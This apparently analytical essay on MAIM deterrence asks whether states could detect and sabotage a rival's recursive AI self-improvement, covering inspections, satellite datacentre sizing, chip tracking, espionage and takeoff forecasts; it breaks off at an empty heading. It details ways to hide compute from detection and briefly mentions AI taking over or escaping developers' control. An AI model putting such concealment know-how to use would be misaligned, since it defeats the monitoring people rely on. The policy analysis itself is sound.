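Independent analysts disagreed sharply that month about how close a recursion was. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times its historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance. From this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluded nearly the opposite from OpenAI's figures. Benchmark extrapolations had suggested that by September the best models could do tasks that take a person almost 27 hours, with 80 per cent success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the length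 OpenAI's internal data showed, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes.

A government that believed Mowshowitz would have had to prepare for an attack within months, while one that believed Naam could have waited. Intelligence analysts in Beijing or Moscow would presumably have had the same argument with less information.

A numerical threshold wouldn't settle whether a developer had crossed the line. Suppose states had agreed that AI must not double the pace of research. METR's estimate for Anthropic had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company might have been well below or well above the limit. METR had more access than a foreign government is likely to get.

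### Inspections and the threat behind them

A rival could learn much more from inspectors than from published figures. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack when a recursion begins unless it can tell that one has begun. If it needs inspections to know that, it can't use the threat to get them.

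The one way out he sees is to threaten something other than the suspected recursion. A state could demand access and, if the other side refused, attack harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He calls this unprecedented and compares it to blackmail. Even if the threat worked, the state would have to examine very carefully whatever it had forced the other side to show.

Spies can provide a rough first picture, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to supplement espionage. A state could also make a rival's refusal to allow inspections its red line. A refusal would be easy to observe, the red line would be easy to communicate, and no one would have to define autonomous research. But the attacker would then be punishing secrecy, and states have many reasons for secrecy besides hiding an intelligence recursion, such as protecting trade secrets and military work.

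Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a gentler route, in which states voluntarily open their datacentres to inspection. A state has an incentive to do this if it wants to develop more capable AI without being attacked. This could work for a state with nothing to hide, but it is less useful for detecting a recursion, because a state running one would gain the most from keeping inspectors out.

### Whether a vague line can deter

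Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. Rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where vague terms such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour well enough. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile.

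The comparison with tax law is good because precise rules show people exactly how far they can go. A ban on "fully autonomous" research would encourage companies to keep one engineer involved, while a vaguer warning against handing AI research over to machines would be harder to evade. The power grid example is also somewhat persuasive. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so such attacks are possible, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to threaten a response with.

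A state can easily avoid attacking a power grid, because its ordinary business doesn't bring it near that line. But an AI company approaches the line whenever it improves its products or saves its researchers time. To keep a safe distance from a vague limit, it would have to give up work that its competitors were doing, without knowing how much to give up.

The timing also differs. After an attack causes a blackout, the victim can count the damage and investigate before deciding whether to respond. A state that fears superintelligence has to decide before the harm occurs, while the evidence is still ambiguous. This is also why the legal comparison is weak. The word "reasonable" works in law because courts rule on real cases, both sides have to accept the ruling, and later cases follow earlier ones. States have no such court for AI research, so a state might first learn that its research crossed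 the line when another state launches a missile at it.

Vagueness about the response, as over Taiwan, is also easier to live with than vagueness about the act. In MAIM, both could be uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example of an empty threshold. They want governments to start with a loose line and clarify it in continuing talks about specific developments. If talks fail, a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. An open cyberattack would be the clearest signal, but Wildeford and Delaney note that the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, might apply to the saboteur. The ambiguity of that threat protects the power grid and could protect datacentres too.

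### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would prefer to draw the line at the physical inputs to AI. A state might threaten to act when a rival builds factories for advanced chips or concentrates too many chips in datacentres. This would be a different kind of regime, because it would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for something similar in *Time* in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue datacentre.

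Chips can be counted, and a factory or a large datacentre takes a long time to build, so a limit on chips gives a rival time to object. It also leaves less room for small steps, because it restricts all research, whereas a ban on one kind of research leaves the chips available for the next most similar kind. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after finding signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power that its reinforcement-learning work devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent, but its work on other models absorbed about 85 per cent of what this freed up.

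A chip limit would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. It would apply to medical research and customer service as well as to a recursion. It would reverse part of the strategy it is meant to save, because Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build more chip factories at home to protect their economies.

A limit on computing power would have been easier to set before the datacentres existed. A limit below the leading companies' current computing power would require them to dismantle some of it, but a higher one might allow a recursion. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same chips, so the limit would have to fall over time. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so China might accept an equal cap that Washington would regard as surrender.

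Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier lines. They write that if a recursion turns out too close to superintelligence to serve as a trigger, inspections could help states commit to limits with a wider margin. They would build verification first and tighten the limits later. Abecassis would start with limits that states can already verify, which seems safer if inspections are as hard to obtain as he thinks.

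### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 were an early test of Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that dialogue would gradually clarify the line. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue that September, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange, on risks and benefits, was due by November.

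The channel could be useful to a deterrence regime because a government that saw something alarming could ask about it before acting, and one that had carried out a limited attack could explain that it was limited. But the two sides would still have to agree on what was alarming. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

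The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. If the term covers every chatbot, a promise not to build superintelligence means nothing, and negotiators will need another name for what Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day after OpenAI published its figures. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's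 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule concerns the use of weapons, so a company could hand all its research to AI without breaking it.

Neither government announced a limit on automated research, model abilities or datacentre size. The United States did tighten export restrictions on advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. This was a restriction on physical inputs, of the kind Abecassis recommends, but it applied only to China's supply.

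## What a rival could see

Even a clear red line is no use to a government that can't tell when its rival has crossed it. That government would want to know how large the rival's AI project is, what its computers are doing, how capable its best model is, and what its owners intend. Some of these are much easier to find out than others. A small research group with commercial satellite images can usually estimate the size of a large datacentre fairly well, but the images don't show what the owners intend to do with it.

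In an essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on things that are easy to count, namely computing power, chips and datacentres. He also argues that AI developers work in too many places for anyone to watch, that spying on them can start a crisis, and that AI may advance faster than observers can follow.

### The size of a project

Epoch AI began its public tracking of large AI datacentres with 13 American sites, as it explained in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, although the margin of error is wide (30 to 79 per cent). Epoch AI's *Methodology* page sets out how the researchers size up a site without entering it:

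1. They start from a news story, a rumour or a company announcement, and search the area on free, low-resolution images for freshly cleared land.
2. They buy a sharper image and look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that sets AI datacentres apart from warehouses and factories.
3. They count the cooling units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment reveals roughly how much power the computers draw.
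4. They divide that power by the amount each chip needs. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

At a Google datacentre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these they calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI thinks four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft datacentre in Wisconsin after mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard datacentres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

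Private companies can buy this sort of intelligence too. SemiAnalysis sells them a model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A national intelligence agency can presumably do better than either group.

The method also works in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI datacentres in the country. It estimates that the campus has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacentre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates the campus's computing power as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a satellite image from August 2026, coloured smears on some of one building's cooling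 fans showed that they were turning, so the researchers judged the building to be in operation (Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* marks the location). However, they had to infer which chips it contained, and the only evidence for a possible expansion to 50 buildings is a single unconfirmed report.

Developers take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. But satellite images show the work from land clearing onwards, so a rival has a good chance of spotting a new site before it starts operating.

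Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how a datacentre's outward signs fade as it shrinks:

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity needed | What an observer sees from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
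| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for datacentres in satellite images. It found every datacentre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single open study with very few small sites, as they acknowledge, and spies with better tools may find smaller datacentres. Electricity records don't solve the problem, because other businesses also use a lot of power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

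Investigators can also look for hidden computing power in sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That many chips could threaten a rival, but mainly if one owner had gathered them, and most of them probably belong to small companies that nobody has bothered to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, adds that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

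A state that deliberately hid a datacentre would be more likely to escape detection than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 would be slightly larger than Huawei's Horinger campus and less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. It would give a state little chance of overtaking the leading companies through computing power alone, but it might be enough for a state with much better algorithms or a stolen model.

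For now, the electricity that AI chips use makes large numbers of them hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A state could supply that secretly with a reactor like those that power aircraft carriers, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. They also note that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as they did a year earlier. If that continues for five years, the same computing power will need only about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what Clymer's program could find.

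A developer could also divide the work among a hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which would add up to the same 100,000. Each site would have rooftop chillers like a hospital's. Training a model across many sites is harder than training it at one, but Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report growing success with it. They think whistleblowers and careful chip tracking could still expose a divided project, because neither depends on finding one big building.

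Arnold's point about dispersion applies to people as well as chips. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, plus several in Europe, and many have more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help "in the far future", when development needs less centralisation. Arnold objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and might not be ready until after someone has passed the critical point.

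### What the computers are doing

A rival can know that a datacentre exists without knowing who is using it. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms like Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI often can't find out which company uses a site or how much of it.

The tenant may be from another country. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, Chinese users would rent foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the estimate for Horinger. An American analyst who counted only the chips on Chinese soil would miss all of this rented computing power.

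A datacentre's power use might show whether it is developing a model or running a finished one for customers. Baker and colleagues list power use as one way to classify what a datacentre is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock, while customers' demand rises and falls over the day. An observer would need fairly detailed measurements to use this difference, probably with help from the site or its electricity supplier.

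The recursion that Hendrycks wants to forbid could look like ordinary business to outsiders. An automated AI researcher is a trained model in use, so ten thousand of them writing code might draw power much like ten thousand customers' coding assistants. They would also run training experiments, but every AI company does that.

Inspectors inside the building could learn far more. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime with cameras that reveal tampering, meters on the power supply and network cables, and monitoring built into the chips. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to check that it gives the result the developer reported. If they still couldn't tell what some machines were doing, they could have those machines switched off.

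Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for sites the inspectors know about. But they don't work out how the United States and China would check each other, or what should happen after a violation. Getting the inspectors in would also be difficult, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a recursion it can't yet detect.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken mutual inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check that nobody was hiding missile deployments. The comparison holds for a project's size but not for its purpose. An aerial photograph of a missile shows a weapon, but a datacentre looks the same from the air whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

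### How capable the best model is

Arnold argues that chips and datacentres are a poor proxy for progress, citing DeepSeek's R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. DeepSeek developed R1 with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. An analyst who judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have expected a weaker model.

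The release shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication inferred that American intelligence agencies had "not gone beyond initial research" to warn them of what DeepSeek had achieved.

This was a failure to recognise how close a follower had come, so it isn't an example of a state missing a rival's decisive lead. But the same mistake could hide such a lead. Better algorithms need no extra land or substation, so a company that found a much more efficient way to automate research could use it on chips it already owned. Besides talent and energy, Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, model designs and efficient uses of data. He is right that these matter, but they are the hardest things to observe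 from outside, so a longer list of indicators won't help much without spies or inspectors.

The surprise ended because DeepSeek published R1. Anyone could then download the model, test it and read how its developers had trained it. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for internal use, the American government might have remained mistaken for months.

Even after DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, outsiders were still investigating whether it had trained the model on Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that question and several claims from a leaked transcript, using public disclosures, technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. The answer matters to Washington because a company that can train leading models on Chinese chips is much less exposed to American export controls.

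### Unreleased models

A model that nobody outside the company can use is even harder to assess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

A rival government could learn from this that both companies had unreleased models powerful enough to contribute to such a discovery, so disabling one company's project would not have removed the ability. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software update won't fix them. They don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Foreign mathematicians can infer from this roughly where to look, and knowing that there is something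 to find also helps them. The companies also brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests how seriously they take the problem.

They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they withheld the exact dates of discovery. The dates would be especially useful to a rival, which can't work out the real American lead in unreleased models without knowing when those models first had the ability. A discovery in June rather than November would mean that a company had the ability five months earlier, and CAISI estimates the whole American lead at only eight months.

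American officials added to the confusion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). An analyst in Beijing would have had the same trouble, and would also have worried that American spies had been using the weaknesses in the meantime.

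Lü (2026) summarised the statement the next morning for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, including the decision to withhold methods and dates. But Chinese officials who relied on public sources still learned of the discovery on a timetable that the companies had worked out with the American government.

The two companies had a reason to disclose something, because banks, governments and software makers need time to replace weak cryptography. They would have no such reason to announce a better way of automating AI research. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models, so the discovery made those models harder for spies to see.

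### What the owners intend

Arnold notes that all the major American laboratories have publicly named AGI or superintelligence as an aim, while China's leading ones speak of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. This doesn't help a rival much, because it can't tell from a goal that every company shares which one is about to act on it. The rival also needs to guess what the company's government would do with a superintelligence, and the government may not have decided.

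Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews are the main sources of information about intentions. Scher and Thiergart think these sources can add confidence that a state has no secret project. A company insider can report that managers are moving chips from serving customers to research. But plans can change in an afternoon, so an accurate report may soon be out of date.

Observers with little evidence of a rival's intentions may rely on suspicion instead. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a speculative post by a self-described non-specialist, proposes that a huge military complex near Beijing might conceal a datacentre for AGI. The writer acknowledges finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to conceal any such evidence. By that reasoning, a search that finds nothing can never clear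 the site. A frightened intelligence agency could make the same mistake, even with better photographs.

States may also try to mislead their rivals. Arnold expects that a state close to superintelligence would spread false information to make its progress look slower, since looking harmless is the easiest way to avoid sabotage. Companies that want investors have an incentive to exaggerate their progress, so a government assessing a rival has to correct for both understatement and exaggeration.

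### Spying as a provocation

Espionage could help with all of this, but it also has the greatest potential to cause a crisis. Arnold points out that checking how close a rival is to superintelligence is hard to separate from stealing the secrets to get there first. A spy who can read a company's training records may also be able to copy its model, or alter the training without anyone noticing. A government that discovers the spy can't easily tell whether he came to observe, steal or sabotage, and if it already expects sabotage, it may assume that is why he came.

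During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying because it made the nuclear standoff safer. Even so, Arnold recalls that botched missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation. Rival states today would probably be less tolerant of spies in their AI laboratories because a stolen model, unlike a photograph of a missile silo, would give the thief much of the capability that the spying was supposed to guard against.

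Ordinary business also creates opportunities to spy. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space in the same datacentres, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device near a competitor's machines. This helps deterrence by making both countries' projects easier to watch, but it also makes them easier to steal from.

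### Missed leads and false alarms

A government relying on this evidence can miss a real bid for superintelligence or raise a false alarm over a harmless project. Arnold gives an example of each. American spies might overlook a powerful new model design in China, and the United States would respond too late. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

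Efforts to avoid one mistake tend to cause more of the other. Suppose a government is watching 500 large datacentres, roughly the number in the world above 10 megawatts by one estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, and one of them contains a secret recursion. If its analysts raise the alarm only when the signs are strong, they might have an 80 per cent chance of catching the guilty site and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others, about five. To raise the chance to 99 per cent, they would have to act on weaker signs and might wrongly flag 10 per cent, or about 50. (The percentages are invented, but any imperfect test involves a trade-off like this.)

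How far a government goes in that direction depends on which mistake it fears more. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious project is a real bid, *M* the cost of ignoring a real bid, and *F* the cost of attacking a harmless project. If an attack would certainly stop a real bid, attacking is the better choice when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If attacking a harmless target is as bad as missing a real bid, the government should attack only when it thinks a real bid is more likely than not. If missing a real bid is nine times as bad, the government should attack whenever it puts the chance of one above 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, nine out of ten targets would be harmless. If missing a real bid is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

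The more decisive governments believe a lead to be, the larger *M* becomes, and the less evidence they will need before they sabotage a rival. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because the belief that makes the threat of sabotage credible also makes mistaken sabotage more likely. Arnold adds that each side will know the other is reasoning this way. A state that expects to be suspected may attack first to protect its own project, even if the suspicion is wrong.

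The harm from a false alarm, *F*, has the opposite effect, raising the evidence a government needs before it attacks. *F* is very large for a missile strike, because bombing a nuclear power's datacentre by mistake could start a catastrophic war. It is much smaller for a quiet cyberattack that the victim may blame on a software fault. By the same formula, covert sabotage would require far weaker evidence than a missile strike, so most mistaken attacks would probably be covert.

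The surprise over R1 will probably affect this balance in the United States. If officials blame an agency for missing one Chinese advance, it has good reason to warn earlier the next time, and some of those warnings will be wrong.

### Weak security as a source of information

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can already see enough, because most AI laboratories have lax security. Delaney likewise expects that American companies won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical developments, including unpublished work.

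This is a good answer to the argument from R1, because a spy who reads the researchers' messages doesn't have to guess their progress from the number of chips. It is also probably still true. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping models from foreign states would take unprecedented security, which companies can't create quickly.

But a rival with good information can still make a bad forecast. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development. He adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such sceptics could receive an accurate report of an American breakthrough and fail to see why it mattered.

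Relying on weak security also means asking companies to keep their security weak. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other countries can see what a project is doing. A company with valuable secrets and customers who expect it to protect their data would find this very hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI moved in the opposite direction as soon as their models found something dangerous.

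### Better verification

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Governments that know little about each other's projects may lash out even if nobody has drawn up an escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make a rival's datacentres more transparent, but that doesn't show that deterrence would work. A state that expects its rival to see very little may think it can get away with a secret project, and Arnold's criticism applies in full to that case. MAIM also requires states to keep weapons ready to use on such limited evidence, which makes each misreading more dangerous than it would be between states with no such plans.

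The best hope is to improve the evidence, and the most practical place to start is with chips, because a handful of companies control the supply. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored datacentre. A search for hidden sites would then need to find only the chips sold before tracking began. Barnett and Scher similarly argue that a secret datacentre would be much less likely if the major powers started tracking all AI chips immediately. Each year of delay adds millions of chips that someone would later have to find.

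Chip tracking would mostly help a state estimate the size of a rival's project. It would not have predicted R1, and it can't show what an unreleased model can do. To learn that, foreign inspectors would have to test the model or watch how the company used it, and no government has offered a rival that kind of access. Chip tracking is still worth having because a state that knows where the chips are has far fewer sites to worry about.

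### What Washington and Beijing can each see

China and the United States don't have the same view of each other:

| | China's view of American projects | The American view of Chinese projects |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Satellite images, online permits, company announcements | Satellite images and estimates of chip supply, with fewer public documents |
| Use of the computers | Spies, helped by weak company security | Spies, who face a harder task, and perhaps foreign landlords |
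| Best model | Public access to released models, spies for the rest | Downloadable models, which anyone can test in detail |
| Intentions | Public debate, leaks, company statements | Official plans, statements by companies with close ties to the state |

American datacentres are unusually easy to study. Developers have to apply for building and air-quality permits, which local authorities often put online and which can include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites. In China, researchers have fewer documents to check against images of the sites, and even the substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings.

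American analysts can make up for some of this by studying supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips Huawei makes by the performance of each, and concluded that its total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. That limits how large an all-Chinese project could be, wherever it is. The limit doesn't apply to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but if the provider is American or friendly to the United States, Washington may be able to learn more about that computing power than about any in Inner Mongolia.

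Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Chinese laboratories have close ties to their government and must assist it when asked. The government also has far fewer restrictions on watching its own citizens than Western governments do, which makes spying there riskier.

This imbalance suits MAIM while the United States is ahead, because the leader is then the country that is worse at hiding its work. China would have a fair chance of noticing an American recursion. If China were ahead, the United States would be less likely to notice a recursion there and would have to threaten sabotage on much weaker evidence.

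Its best source on Chinese AI is the models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. The companies do this partly because they are behind and want users. A company that had pulled ahead, or had begun using its newest model to design the next one, would have good reason to stop releasing its models.

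## How much time a rival would have to respond

A government that notices its rival's recursion has to stop it while that would still do some good. Sabotage can therefore deter only if the response time is shorter than the warning window. The response time, *R*, is how long the rival needs to detect the project, assess it, decide and act. The warning window, *W*, runs from the first sign the rival could detect to the point after which sabotage can no longer restore the balance. The condition is:

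*R* < *W*

The racing state has to believe that its rival would have time to respond, too. If it expects to finish before anyone reacts, the threat of sabotage won't stop it from starting, even if its rival would have been quick enough.

### The dispute over the length of a recursion

Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Abecassis quotes this in his essay for MIRI and replies that others find it plausible that a rival would not have time to identify a recursion and respond. He thinks a red line set as late as a recursion would require a standard of monitoring and a speed of response that seem "practically unattainable".

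Hendrycks and Khoja give their own figure of "months to years" in reply to a figure of days to weeks that they attribute to their critic, but his essay contains no such figure. His objection doesn't depend on one, because a four-month recursion is too fast for a government that takes five months to respond.

Their reply also fits badly with their earlier statement in the same essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage, or lose control of its AI, "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research".

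In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold considers much faster takeoffs, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a fast takeoff as lasting "minutes, hours, or days". He doubts that spies, AI-assisted inspections and prepared attacks could keep up with that. His argument requires only that both powers know such a takeoff is possible, not that it is likely. A government with alarming but unclear reports would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. Waiting would leave less time to respond, and a government that doesn't know how much time it has may decide that any delay is too risky.

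### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by its effects in the physical world. She asks how many times faster than the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics would advance once AI did all the intellectual work. This is the speed-up *s*, applied to physical technology instead of AI research. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will transform the world slowly. Two governments that agree on when a recursion would begin could therefore still disagree completely about how long they would have to respond.

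Two forecasts made in 2025 are at the short end of "months to years". *AI 2027* allows nine months between a superhuman programmer and superintelligence, and Hendrycks's own illustration allows about a year.

The AI Futures Project has since produced more detailed forecasts of when AI will reach two milestones, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every task. In November 2026 all the forecasters in the group expected the first milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

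They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |
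| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, with superintelligence about a year from now if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion |

The first three methods may underestimate the speed of AI progress because they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The third could instead overestimate it, because staff may think AI helps them more than it does.

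These forecasts rely heavily on one piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from this estimate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

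Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

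A different assumption about research skill produces a much slower takeoff. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which developers can measure and so train for. The second is knowing whether a measured gain is useful in practice, which is much harder to check. In the main scenario, AI improves at the second kind six times more slowly than at the first, and top-expert AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. Nobody has properly tested the assumption behind this difference.

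Most of these dates are for when a recursion would start, but a saboteur also needs to know how long it would last. The AI Futures model puts a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027, and ronbodkin gives the group's median date for top-expert AI as July 2027, about five months later. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide, and top-expert AI may still fall short of superintelligence. Davidson's model allows about a year for the whole progression from the AI of November 2026.

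Other forecasts that month varied widely. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave early 2028 as a possible median date for superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected further reactions to METR's findings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical.

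Forecasts also change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. A government that had planned around the August forecast would have lost a year or more of preparation time by November.

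Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that forecasters mostly expect months to years, and none of these forecasts gives days to weeks. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ronbodkin's model derives from the AI Futures model and most of the November forecasts respond to the same METR report. The more worrying forecasts also give months rather than years, and whether that is "plenty of time" depends on how quickly a government can act.

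### How long a response takes

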